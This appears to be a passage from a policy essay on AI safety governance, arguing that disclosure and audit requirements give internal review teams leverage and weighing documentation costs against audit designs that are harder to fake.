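Outside requirements can give a safety team bargaining power. If a head of review has too few chips to finish her tests, she can point out that the EU code requires adequate computing power. The company's lawyers then have a reason to support her request, because it concerns compliance as well as safety. Interviews with responsible-AI staff, described earlier, suggest that executives often act only under outside pressure. A legal duty makes that pressure more constant than public interest does, since public interest fades after an incident.

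Paperwork can take up much of a review team's time, though. If a team of ten reviewers has 16,000 working hours a year and handles 20 releases, rules that add 160 hours of documentation to each release would take 3,200 hours, a fifth of the team's time. This may still be worthwhile if writing the documents makes reviewers notice gaps in their evidence, but not if they copy last year's text and change the model's name.

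Companies can reduce compliance work by covering several laws in one document, as OpenAI (2026) does with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A compliance team can maintain such a document while evaluators keep testing, but its writers may lose touch with the people who do the work. Each quarter, an internal auditor could pick ten statements from the document and ask the responsible engineers to show that each one is true.

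A rule's design matters more than how much paperwork it produces. A company can easily meet a duty to "describe governance practices" with a well-written description, but it is much harder to fake an anonymous staff survey run by an outsider, a list of computing requests that managers refused, or a test in which the auditor plants a fault to see who finds it. A good description still has some value, because staff, assessors and courts can try to hold the company to a clear promise it has published.

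Disclosure rules therefore seem likely to help most at companies that already have a capable review team, by making the team harder to ignore. At a company without one, a disclosure law may produce little except a document. Auditors with real access could tell these companies apart, which is an argument for Illinois's approach and for a bill before Congress that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. But an annual audit would still miss most releases, and competent auditors are scarce. Lawmakers could begin with the few developers whose models have crossed the highest capability thresholds, and require another audit whenever one of those developers' models crosses a new threshold.
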